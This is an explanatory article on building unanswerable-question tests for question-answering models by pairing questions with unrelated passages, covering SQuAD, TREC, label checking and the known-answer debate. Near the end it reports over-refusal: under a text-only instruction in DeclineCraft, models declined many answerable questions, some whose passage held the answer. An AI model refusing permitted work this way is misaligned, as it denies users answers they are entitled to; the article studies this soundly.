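# Negative sampling for testing whether question-answering models abstain

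## What is an unanswerable question, and why put some in a test?

Negative sampling is an easy way to test whether a question-answering model abstains when a text does not contain the answer. The tester pairs questions that people wrote about one document with passages from other documents, then counts how often the model answers anyway.

The underlying task is reading comprehension, which *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes as reading a text and then answering questions about it. The task involves a question, an answer, and a context, which is the passage or set of passages the model must answer from. The paper's Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text, so every answer is a span,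 a run of consecutive words in the paragraph.

A question is answerable if its context supports an answer, and unanswerable otherwise. The same question can therefore be answerable with one context and unanswerable with another. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) uses the term "negative example", or "negative" for short, for a question paired with a context that cannot answer it. The right response to a negative is to abstain, which means saying that the context does not answer the question.

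Some researchers use "abstention" more broadly. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count any response that refrains from answering directly, including "I don't know" and answers to only part of the question. This wider sense can include responses given for different reasons. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives the same "I don't know" to a question without an answer and to a mathematics problem that is too hard for it, but a tester can learn about the context only from the first.

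### One question, three passages

One question in SQuAD is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The accompanying paragraph defines precipitation as a product of condensation that falls under gravity, so the answer is "gravity".

The same question becomes unanswerable when paired with the paragraph about oxygen that Rajpurkar's team showed to crowdworkers in its instructions. That paragraph covers oxygen's atomic number, its share of the atmosphere and its abundance in the Earth's crust, but it doesn't mention rain or snow, so a model limited to that paragraph should abstain.

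Deleting the first sentence of the weather paragraph makes a harder case. The remaining text lists types of precipitation such as drizzle, sleet and graupel, and explains that droplets merge when they collide with other drops or with ice crystals. The question no longer has an answer, because the collisions cause precipitation to form, not to fall. This case is harder because the text is still on topic and the collisions look like the cause the question asks for. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses this kind of edit on linguistic puzzles, removing one example from the context of each solvable puzzle to make an unsolvable version.

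The line between answerable and unanswerable questions is not always this clear, because readers bring their own knowledge. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, takes a sentence about Union forces confronting a Confederate army at the Battle of Olustee and asks which war the battle belonged to. The sentence does not name the war, but many Americans could identify it. Fewer could identify the war for the Battle of White Mountain. Davis expects dataset builders to avoid such questions because human judges would probably disagree about them.

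Judges disagree about simpler questions too. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked additional crowdworkers to answer the questions in SQuAD's development and test sets. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers marked the question as unanswerable, although its writer had highlighted an answer.

### What a guaranteed answer rewards

In the 2016 dataset, later called SQuAD 1.1, every paragraph contains the answer to its questions. A typical model scores each span in the paragraph and returns the one with the highest score. Some span always scores highest, so the model would return a few words even from the paragraph on oxygen. SQuAD 1.1 tests whether the returned span is correct, but not whether its score was high enough to justify answering.

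A model can pick the best available span with very little reading. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described a rule that chooses a span of the type the question asks for, close to words that also occur in the question. Their example asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage gives dates for two palaces and then for the church, "1688-1692", and the rule picks the right ones because they are next to the church's name. If the passage left out the church's dates, the rule would return the nearest remaining ones, 1677–1696, which are those of Wilanow Palace.

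Weissenborn and colleagues built two models around this rule and scored them by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The first, which mostly ignored word order, scored 56.2 on the development set. The second, FastQA, used a recurrent network (which reads words in sequence) and marked context words that also appeared in the question. It scored 77.1 on the test set, against 77.9 for the best single model then on the leaderboard. The researchers also checked some of FastQA's output by hand and found that the rule accounted for about 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 mistakes. These samples are small and the judgments are the researchers' own, but the results fit with how well such simple models did.

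Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this weakness directly by adding a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question without answering it. In one example, a model correctly identified John Elway from the paragraph as the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. It switched to Jeff Dean after the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell by 13.1 points on the same material, with much of the drop due to mistakes unrelated to the added sentences.

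The experiment showed that the models could hardly distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares its vocabulary. A model needs that distinction to abstain, but the experiment did not measure abstention itself, because all of those paragraphs still contained the correct answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang trace both earlier results partly to the guarantee that the paragraph contains an answer. A model trained and tested this way can select the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. This interpretation is plausible, and it led them to add unanswerable questions in a new version, SQuAD 2.0.

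Guaranteeing that every question has an answer affects training as well as scoring. Davis notes that a system trained only on answerable questions will always produce an answer, since every training example called for one. He quotes an earlier review's example of the same problem with pictures, in which a system asked "What color is the horse?" about a picture without a horse can answer "brown" with very high confidence.

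A model that abstained every time would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, so tests mix answerable and unanswerable ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* reports an evaluation on AbstentionBench in which 3,678 of 8,220 prompts (44.7%) are unanswerable.

### Earlier tests with missing answers

Researchers put unanswerable questions into tests long before SQuAD. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, ran a yearly question-answering track in which systems searched a large document collection for short snippets containing an answer. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) traces work on unanswerable questions back to this track and cites its 2002 overview, but the organisers had already stopped guaranteeing an answer in the collection in 2001. Ellen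 Voorhees's overview of the 2001 track, in NIST's *Proceedings*, explains that they did this to make the task more realistic and more difficult. Systems were to return "NIL" if they found no answer.

According to NIST's *Main Task* (2002) page, 49 of the 2001 questions had no known answer in the collection, and "NIL" counted as correct for those. The organisers' assessors had looked for answers while developing the questions and left a blank where they found none, but participating systems later found correct answers to some of those questions. Nobody can read a whole collection for every question, so a "no answer" label may only mean that nobody has found an answer.

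Checking whether a text answers a question is much easier when the text is a single paragraph, and Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) took advantage of this in *WIKIQA*. They drew 3,047 questions from Bing search logs and matched each to the summary section of a Wikipedia page that users had clicked on. Crowdworkers then marked which sentences, if any, answered the question. For 1,805 questions (59%), none did. Earlier datasets for selecting the sentence that answers a question had excluded such questions.

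Yang and colleagues kept the unanswerable questions and proposed a task called answer triggering, in which a system decides whether any candidate sentence answers the question and, if one does, returns it. The usual measures could not score this task because they depend only on how high the correct sentence ranks among the others. The researchers instead required the top sentence's score to pass a threshold before the system answered. Their best system reached an F1 of about 32, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of answerable questions it got right. They argued for the harder task on the grounds that, in a working system, another component selects the candidate sentences and cannot guarantee that the answer is among them.

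### Four reasons for having no answer

A question can be unanswerable because of its context or because of the question itself, and this affects how a tester can produce it. The table lists four cases.

| Reason | Example | Could another passage answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text is unrelated | "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the paragraph on oxygen | Yes |
| The text is related but lacks the fact | "Where did John marry?", with "John was born in New York" | Yes |
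| The question has a false premise | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?", with a text saying that the extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread | No, though it could correct the premise |
| Nobody knows the fact | "How many people spoke the first human language?" | No |

The example about John comes from Sulem and colleagues, who pair it with a second question, "When was John born?" The sentence answers neither question. It contains no date, but it does contain a place, New York, which a model could wrongly give as the location of the wedding. A plausible answer is a span like "New York" that has the type the question asks for but is wrong.

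Kirichenko and colleagues make much the same distinction as the table's last column, separating questions that more context would make answerable from those that would stay unanswerable no matter what detail was added. Their full list also includes subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained. They warn that the categories overlap.

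Drawing negatives from other documents tests the cases in the first two rows. It keeps the question and replaces the text, so the model gets an unrelated text or, if the tester draws from the same topic, a related text that lacks the fact. It does not create false premises or unknowable facts, with a partial exception for pictures. Davis describes a 2016 study that paired images with questions at random. A question about a horse can then easily be paired with a photograph that shows there is no horse, whereas a paragraph that doesn't mention a horse does not rule one out.

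Results on one type of unanswerable question don't reliably predict results on another. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The rate of correct abstention ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. On questions whose answers had changed since training, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less often when they should have.

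All these categories describe the question or its context. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects that they stay the same for every model and so cannot explain why a particular model fails. Staying the same is an advantage for a negative drawn from another document, because the tester knows the right response before running any model.

### The same term in training

"Negative sampling" more often refers to a training method. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced it under that name for learning word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. For each word, the model receives one word that occurred near it in real text and a few "noise" words drawn at random, and it learns to tell the real neighbour from the noise. Using 5 to 20 noise words per real neighbour worked well on small datasets,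 and as few as 2 to 5 worked well on large ones.

Developers of search models do something similar with passages. Training pulls a query's representation towards that of a relevant passage and pushes it away from those of irrelevant passages, the negatives. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) compared, as negatives, random passages, passages that answer other questions, and passages that share many words with the question but do not contain the answer. Both of these uses of negatives are meant to improve the model, whereas an abstention test leaves the model unchanged and only counts its responses.

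Passages used as negatives can be relevant, which causes problems in both search training and testing. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports an estimate that 70% of the top-ranked passages without a relevance label are relevant. Training on those relevant passages as negatives penalises the model for correctly treating them as relevant. If a supposed negative in a test contains the answer, the test would mark a correct response as a failure.

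### What the model knows and what it looks up

A language model can answer "gravity" when given a paragraph about oxygen, or no paragraph, by drawing on its parametric knowledge. This is the information it learned in training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An answer from parametric knowledge can be true even if the context doesn't support it.

Retrieval-augmented generation means answering a question with a language model that receives passages from a search system. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named the method and combined the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an external memory that people can inspect and update. According to *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), retrieval helps models with factual questions beyond their training data but requires more storage and computation. The search can also miss the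 answer, as Yang and colleagues warned about candidate sentences. The model then has a question that its passages don't answer, as in a negative example, though no tester created it.

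## How are unrelated questions and passages added to a test set?

A tester can make negatives from any dataset that pairs questions with passages, usually without writing new questions. The simplest methods delete the passage or replace it with an unrelated one. Other methods replace it with a passage close to the question's topic, which makes the missing answer harder to notice, but such a passage is also more likely to contain the answer.

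### Deleting or replacing the passage

The extreme case of an unrelated passage is an empty context, a negative made by deleting the passage and keeping the question. Its label cannot be wrong, because an empty text supports no answer, but a model can recognise it without reading anything. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) mentions that participants in the MTRAG benchmark noticed that every unanswerable item in the answer-writing task came with empty reference passages. A system could abstain correctly on that task just by checking whether it had received any text. Such a clue is a construction artifact, a trace of how the tester made the negatives that lets a model spot them without reading for the answer.

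A random negative pairs a question with a passage drawn at random from another document. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) makes both empty and random negatives from the same items of Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages. For a query about which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the original passage lists Ukraine's neighbours, while the random passage is about the Hindu sage Valmiki and the life of Rama. The test set has 1,365 empty contexts and 1,365 random ones, all for the same questions, so any difference in a model's behaviour comes from the context.

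The tester can also keep the passage and use a question from another document. For example, the SQuAD paragraph on precipitation could get the question "When is the Members Debate held?", which crowdworkers wrote about the Scottish Parliament. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, describe this as a simple baseline but object that counting shared words would be enough to detect the mismatch.

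A tester can create a mismatched pair by changing either the passage or the question. If the tester changes the passage, each question appears once with an answer and once without, so its wording cannot reveal the label. Changing the question gives passages the same protection. In *SCENE*, Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023) get both advantages by randomly shuffling the questions in a batch of question–passage pairs while leaving the passages in place. They discard any question that lands back on its own passage, which happens to one question per batch on average, whatever the batch size.

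### Another paragraph of the same article

A hard negative has a context that resembles the question's topic or ranks high in a search, yet lacks the answer. The article that the question came from is an obvious place to look for one. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, ranked the paragraphs of each article by how well their words matched the question, using a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a paragraph, and less weight the more paragraphs contain it. In its basic form, with N paragraphs of which n contain the word:

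weight = (occurrences in the paragraph) × log(N / n)

Clark and Gardner weighted words by their rarity in the question's own documents instead of the whole collection, so that a word found throughout an article would count for little. Their example question is "What is the largest living subspecies of the tiger?" In an article of 40 paragraphs that all mention tigers, "tiger" gets a weight of log(40/40), or zero. If only five paragraphs contain "largest", each occurrence counts for log(40/5), or about 2.1. The program turns the question and each paragraph into lists of these weights, then picks the paragraph whose list is closest in direction to the question's (the smallest cosine distance).

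They used the ranking to train models to give low confidence to paragraphs without an answer. For each SQuAD question, they took the four best-matching paragraphs from the article and sampled two of them in every pass through the training data. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the same method for a test, adding roughly one question paired with a paragraph that doesn't answer it for every answerable question, but found that the chosen paragraphs were often not very relevant because a single article offers few paragraphs to choose from.

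Searching a larger pool of passages gives closer matches. Fu and colleagues searched all the passages in their training set with BM25, a word-matching score related to TF-IDF, and took the best match that did not contain the answer. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) also excludes passages that contain the answer, but searches only within the article.

### The right entity, the wrong fact

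A passage on the same topic as a question may not mention the person or place in the question. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, made sure that their passages mentioned that person or place. They wanted a model to fill in a database of facts, such as each person's spouse or occupation, so it had to detect when a sentence did not state the fact.

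The researchers started from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and found the first sentence in the matching Wikipedia article that contained both the entity and the answer. Crowdworkers wrote question templates such as "Who is x married to?", and 1,192 templates covering 120 relations passed the checks. To make a negative example, the researchers kept the entity but paired a question about one relation with a sentence about another. For example, they paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence saying that she is a German politician and the Chancellor of Germany. A program confirmed that the sentence did not contain the recorded answer. This produced over 2 million negative examples.

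All of these sentences mention the entity in the question, so a model cannot reject a sentence just because the name is missing. Many still contain nothing that looks like an answer. Levy and colleagues read 40 negatives and found a plausible answer in 14. In one of the 14, the question is who John McCain is married to, and the sentence says that he chose Sarah Palin as his running mate.

The check for the answer can miss answers that are not in the database. If Wikidata lists only one of a person's two occupations, a sentence that states the other will pass the check even though it answers the question. When the team examined 50 mistakes from one of its experiments, it attributed 36% to annotation errors, mostly facts missing from Wikidata.

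### Search results without the answer

The most closely related negatives come from searching with the question itself and removing the passages that contain the answer. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages per question and took the most relevant one that did not contain the answer. For comparison, they took a random passage from another question's results. They were studying distraction, so they added these passages to one that did contain the answer. A tester who wants negatives would have to leave out the passage with the answer.

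Some datasets come with suitable passages. Each HotpotQA question needs two paragraphs to answer and also comes with distractor paragraphs. *AGent* (2023) uses two randomly chosen distractors as the context of an unanswerable question. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), three Japanese speakers wrote the questions and collected both supporting and non-supporting documents. The version in which the model should abstain keeps only the non-supporting documents, in random order.

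Removing the answer is hard because someone has to know which passages contain it. Benchmarks usually list the relevant documents for each question, so it is convenient to treat any set of search results that includes none of them as a negative. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this shortcut on 858 questions from conversations, using four search systems that each returned five documents. A language model then judged whether the documents supported the core of the reference answer. Among the sets without a listed document, it found the answer in 28% of those from the weakest search system and 72% of those from the strongest.

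A better search system finds the answer in documents that nobody had listed. For the second-best system, 16% of these supposed negatives contained near copies of listed documents under another identifier. The judge could have been too generous, but a further experiment suggests that most of the answers were there. A small language model answered 62–67% of the questions correctly from contexts that the judge had marked as sufficient, compared with 1% without any documents. A tester who builds negatives from search results therefore has to read the remaining documents. For *LIT-RAGBench*, two people reviewed every item.

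*DeclineCraft* (2026) writes new questions about facts that the searchable collection lacks. A language model receives a passage from outside the collection and the three most similar passages from inside the collection, so that it can ask about something the collection doesn't cover. The same model writes the answerable questions by the same steps. The researchers compared three models and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording alone.

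### Editing the question instead

All these methods leave the wording of existing questions alone, but another option is to keep the passage and change the question so that the passage no longer answers it. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) does this with two kinds of swap. Given a text about Bermuda's bats and the question "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?", an antonym swap changes "native" to "foreign", and an entity swap changes "Bermuda" to "United States". The new entity always comes from the same text and has the same type as the old one, so the question stays on topic and still asks for the same sort of answer.

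Such edits can fail because the passage may also answer the new question. For example, "When was Twilight Princess launched in North America?" becomes "When was Twilight Princess launched in Japan?", but the text also says that the game reached Japan a month later. Similarly, the sentence that answers "Chopin's father married who?" also answers the edited question, "Chopin's mother married who?"

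Gautam and colleagues asked three annotators to judge four sets of 100 questions. One set came from their own swaps and another from SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers. A third came from a neural model that Zhu and colleagues had trained on pairs of similar answerable and unanswerable questions, and the fourth from CRQDA, a larger model that paraphrases questions.

| Source of the questions | Share unanswerable | Share related to the text | Readability (1 to 3) |
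|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 0.56 | 0.98 | 2.46 |
| CRQDA | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
| Antonym and entity swaps | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2.69 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.91 |

CRQDA has the most reliable labels, but largely because many of its questions make little sense. Even among the crowdworkers' questions, these annotators judged 17% to be answerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 7% to be answerable in their sample of 100, so some of the noise depends on who is judging.

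Writing questions by hand also costs money. Rajpurkar's team paid $10.50 an hour and allowed seven minutes for up to five questions on a paragraph, which comes to at least about 25 cents a question. Swapping whole passages is practically free, and the "unanswerable" label is far more reliable when the new passage is random. However, a random passage has little to do with the question.

### The random swap as an algorithm

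Suppose item i in a dataset consists of a question, its passage and a list of accepted answers. The swap then works as follows.

1. Fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, and publish it with the test.
2. For question i, draw an item j at random from the pool, with j different from i, and take its passage.
3. If the passage comes from the same document as question i, draw again.
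4. Search the passage for every accepted answer to question i. If one occurs, draw again.
5. Store question i with this passage and label the pair "unanswerable".
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until question i has several different passages, then go on to the next question.

Fixing the seed gives every model the same negatives and lets other people rebuild the test.

Step 3 is necessary because each SQuAD paragraph has several questions, so a different item can have the same passage. The SQuAD 1.1 development set covers only 48 articles, so at least about 2% of random draws come from the question's own article. A tester who wants negatives from the same article would skip this step and require only a different paragraph.

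The search in step 4 should ignore the same details as the scoring program, such as punctuation and articles like "the". Clark and Gardner noticed that a literal search missed some text that the official scoring program would have accepted. The check also rejects many good negatives, because an answer like "two" occurs in many unrelated passages. This hardly matters with a random swap, since the program making the swap can draw again.

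Drawing several passages for each question keeps the result from depending on one unlucky choice. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) uses five. Five passages for each of 1,000 questions make 5,000 negatives, but these are not independent observations, because a model that knows the answer to a question may give it all five times. The margin of error should therefore be calculated with the question as the unit.

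### Pool, length and ratio

How closely the passages relate to the questions depends on the pool they are drawn from. Drawing from the same article keeps the subject constant, but another paragraph may repeat the answer. Drawing from other documents in the same corpus makes this unlikely while preserving the style and format. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) did this in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, taking the passage of a random question from the same dataset's training portion. Using a different corpus makes an accidental answer even less likely, but it can introduce an artifact. For example, if every answerable question comes with an encyclopedia paragraph and every negative with a news story, a model can learn to abstain whenever the passage is a news story.

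Length can also reveal which items are negatives. For HotpotQA, *AGent* uses two paragraphs for both answerable and unanswerable items, so the amount of text is similar. For Natural Questions, the answerable items come with a single extracted passage and the unanswerable ones with an entire Wikipedia page. A model that abstained on every long text would do well on these items, and a model that didn't use this shortcut could still fail on the negatives because of their length.

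A tester can avoid this by cutting passages to a common length or by drawing replacements of similar length. For training, *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions (Full Thesis)* (2024) builds irrelevant paragraphs with a length distribution similar to that of the relevant ones. When the negatives come from search results, removing the passages with answers shortens the context, and the tester can fill the gap with lower-ranked results.

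Shortening a passage can remove the answer to an answerable question. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) cuts SQuAD paragraphs at 150 words and keeps an answerable question only if an accepted answer remains in full at its recorded position. It uses each paragraph for one answerable and one unanswerable question, so the two don't differ in passage length or topic. It takes at most three such pairs from any article so that no subject dominates.

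Test designers must also choose how many negatives to include. Levy and colleagues used one per answerable question in both training and testing. SQuAD 2.0 has about the same ratio in its development and test sets, but only one negative for every two answerable questions in its training set. Adding one copy of each question with its passage swapped gives an even split and allows a direct comparison of the same question with and without its answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) extends this pairing to four versions of each question, with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading contexts.

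An even split is convenient but not necessarily realistic. Gautam and colleagues cite a figure that 37% of fact-seeking Google queries could not be answered from the Wikipedia page among the top search results. The ratio does not affect the false answer rate, which is the share of negatives the model answers instead of abstaining on, but it does affect any score that combines both kinds of question. For example, a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0's test set because 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are negatives.

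The number of negatives also limits how precisely a test can measure the abstention rate. If a model answers half of 400 independent negatives, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Halving that margin requires 1,600 negatives.

### How a swap goes wrong

Some questions make sense only with their original text. For example, "Who is the author?" has an answer in any passage that names the author of something. Clark and Gardner read 500 random SQuAD questions to see how common such questions are. They could understand 67.4% of them without any text. For another 22.6%, they needed the article's title, as with "What individual is the school named after?", from the article on Harvard University. For the remaining 10%, they needed the paragraph, as with "What was the first step in the reforms?"

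Nearly a third of the questions therefore lose part of their meaning when they are separated from their article. Most will still be paired with a passage that doesn't mention a school or reforms. But if the Harvard question is paired with a passage that says who another school was named after, that person is a correct answer. The answer check doesn't catch this, because it looks for John Harvard. A tester can leave out vague questions or add the article's title to them ("What individual is Harvard University named after?").

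The check also misses answers that are worded differently. If the accepted answer is "1,160,000 square miles", a passage with "1.16 million square miles" will pass. Rajpurkar and colleagues warn of such paraphrases in any automatic pairing. They are rare in random passages, which seldom discuss the fact, but much more common in search results. One of Kochergin and Konovalov's questions is why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. A supposedly irrelevant document explained that the meters use an enzyme that reacts very specifically with D-glucose. A search for a fixed phrase is unlikely to catch such an explanation.

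Searching a passage for the original answer doesn't work for yes/no questions, because the words "yes" and "no" rarely appear in the passage that answers them. A model can also match the original answer about half the time by guessing, without using any text. When Wen and colleagues paired biomedical yes/no questions with random passages, the models they tested tended to answer "no" instead of abstaining, seemingly because they took missing information as a denial. "No" may even be correct when the question is about the text itself, such as "Does the article mention side effects?", and the new article doesn't mention any. Testers can exclude yes/no questions or report them separately.

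### Checking the labels by hand

Since no automatic check catches everything, the tester should read a random sample of the finished pairs. Suppose that 200 pairs contain no answerable one. This doesn't prove that the whole set is clean, but it limits how many errors there can be. If a share p of all pairs were answerable, the chance of finding none in 200 would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself 200 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

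(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0149

If the tester finds no answerable pairs, the upper bound on the mislabelling rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of pairs checked. For 200 pairs, that is 1.5%, or 15 mislabelled pairs in 1,000. Lowering the bound to 5 in 1,000 would take 600 pairs with no answerable ones among them. If the tester finds one answerable pair among the 200, the bound rises to about 2.35%.

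The calculation assumes that the reader makes no mistakes. Kochergin and Konovalov ran a much larger check with language models as the readers. They paired each of 858 questions with the search results for a question from another conversation on the same general subject, after removing any documents listed as relevant. Qwen3-14B marked none of these contexts as sufficient to answer the paired question, which puts the upper bound at 3/858, or 0.35%, while phi-4 marked 35 of them (4.1%) as sufficient.

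Readers can also overlook answers. Qwen3-14B found no support for the answer in 56 (6.5%) of the 858 contexts made up of documents listed as relevant. If a reader misses the same share of answerable pairs, dividing the bound by 0.935 corrects for it. This raises the 1.5% bound from the sample of 200 to 1.6%, a much smaller change than the gap between the two models' verdicts.

Even a 1.5% mislabelling rate matters when a model rarely answers negatives. Suppose a model answers 1% of the true negatives and all of the mislabelled pairs. In a set of 1,000 pairs with 15 mislabelled, it would answer about 25, and 15 of those answers would be legitimate. Reading the 25 answered pairs would then be more useful to the tester than drawing another random sample.

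## Should a model abstain if it already knows the answer?

A model asked what causes precipitation to fall can answer "gravity" from memory even when the passage it is given is about oxygen. Researchers disagree about whether a test should count this answer as a failure.

On the text-only view, answering from memory is a failure, because the user supplied a text and wanted an answer from it. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) describes answering from the text as the expected behaviour when a document updates, corrects or contradicts what a model learned in training. This view is strongest when the question is about the text itself. For example, someone who asks for the notice period in a contract has no use for the period that most contracts set.

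On the two-source view, a model may use either the text or its parametric knowledge, and should abstain only if neither provides the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) sorts questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it, and counts abstention as correct only in the group where neither is true. Judging by the passages alone would have treated as unanswerable 1,978 TriviaQA questions that Llama 2 13B could answer from memory.

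The two views differ only on questions that the model can answer without the text, but this can greatly change its score. Suppose a model is given 100 questions with unrelated passages, correctly answers the 60 it already knows, and abstains on the other 40. Its false answer rate is 60% on the text-only view and zero on the two-source view.

### What an ideal model would do

Shaier and colleagues take the two-source view and set out how an ideal model would respond to six kinds of context.

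| Context | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Original passage with distracting words added | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| Passage altered to give a different answer | The altered answer | The altered answer |
| Altered passage with distracting words added | The altered answer | The altered answer |
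| No passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer or "unanswerable" |
| Random passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer or "unanswerable" |

A relevant passage should override what the model knows, because facts change after training, but an irrelevant one should make no difference. A model that knows the answer is "gravity" should therefore still give it when shown the oxygen paragraph. The table lists wrong answers as acceptable alongside "unanswerable" because some models have to give an answer. The researchers add that a model should give the same answer with a random passage as with no passage, even if that answer is wrong.

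Applying the table requires finding out what each model knows. The researchers asked every question without a passage and counted it as known if the model answered correctly. *UniKnow* (2025) also estimates a model's knowledge by asking questions without context. Shaier and colleagues avoided SQuAD 2.0 because its unanswerable questions come without correct answers, so they couldn't check whether a model knew them. They used the original SQuAD and four other datasets instead, and paired each question with five random passages from the same dataset.

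All 15 systems the researchers tested kept their answers more often on known questions than on unknown ones. T5-base, a language model they fine-tuned on SQuAD, gave the same answer with a random passage for 65.1% of known questions and 21.3% of unknown ones. The researchers suggest that models are more confident on known questions and so less likely to change their answers.

These figures measure how consistently the model keeps its answer, not whether it abstains. T5-base was fine-tuned only on answerable questions, so under the text-only view it would fail on nearly every random passage, whether it kept its answer or changed it.

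The split into known and unknown questions is also rough. T5-base knew only 0.9% of the SQuAD questions, or about 50, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few. The count is low partly because they required an exact match with the accepted answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence didn't count. By this measure GPT-3.5 knew 0.3% of the SQuAD questions. But two annotators read 100 of its responses and judged that 28% answered the question, so some of the "unknown" questions were probably known.

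Guessing causes the opposite error in multiple-choice tests. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, a model called Longformer answered 32.3% correctly without a passage, when guessing alone would give about 25%. If k is the share that it really knew and it guessed the rest, then:

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.323, so k ≈ 0.097

Lucky guesses would then account for about 70% of its "known" questions. This may explain why its consistency was nearly the same on known questions (53.5%) as on unknown ones (50.2%).

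The researchers also looked at whether models that cope better with distracting words are more consistent. They say in the introduction that they are, but conclude in the results section that they are not necessarily, and their figures support the later conclusion. On unknown MedMCQA questions, distracting words lowered accuracy by 17 points for Longformer and 23 points for another model, BigBird. Yet BigBird kept its answer slightly more often than Longformer when given a random passage.

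Unrelated text can also stop larger language models from using what they know, so they may abstain or give a different answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model asked who directed *The Dark Knight* after a passage about medieval poetry. It cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not use an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when given a context, relevant or not. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* mentions that Wen and colleagues sometimes found that models abstained more when the context was replaced with irrelevant text.

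### Telling the model to use only the text

The simplest fix is to tell the model to answer only from the passage. Answering "gravity" would then break an explicit rule and count as a failure under both views.

*DeclineCraft*, a benchmark of questions about the video game Minecraft, tested this remedy on six open-weight models in nine configurations, using a text-only instruction from another abstention benchmark, RefusalBench. Each question came with only the top-ranked search passage. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable questions.

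Many of those extra refusals were correct under the instruction. The search found the source passage for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly might have declined up to 54%. A model that declined 78% must also have refused some questions when the retrieved passage contained the answer.

The instruction therefore works well for a test of reading, where the tester knows which passages contain the answer. In a working search system, it makes the model withhold useful answers whenever the search fails to find the right passage. It also leaves the cause of a failure unclear, because a model that answers "gravity" may have ignored the instruction or misread the passage. In *DisentQA*, Neeman and colleagues train a model to give two separate answers, one from the passage and one from its own knowledge.

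### Removing questions the model already knows

A tester can also ask each question without a passage and drop the ones the model gets right. If the model answers any of the remaining questions when given an unrelated passage, that is a failure under both views.

This filter can leave few questions to test. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, gave models TriviaQA questions without the accompanying documents. GPT-4o's answers exactly matched the accepted ones for 86.4% of the questions, so the filter would leave fewer than 14%. Llama 3 8B's matched for only 33.5%, which would leave about two thirds. The two models would then be tested on different sets of questions, and GPT-4o's set would contain only those that were hardest for it.

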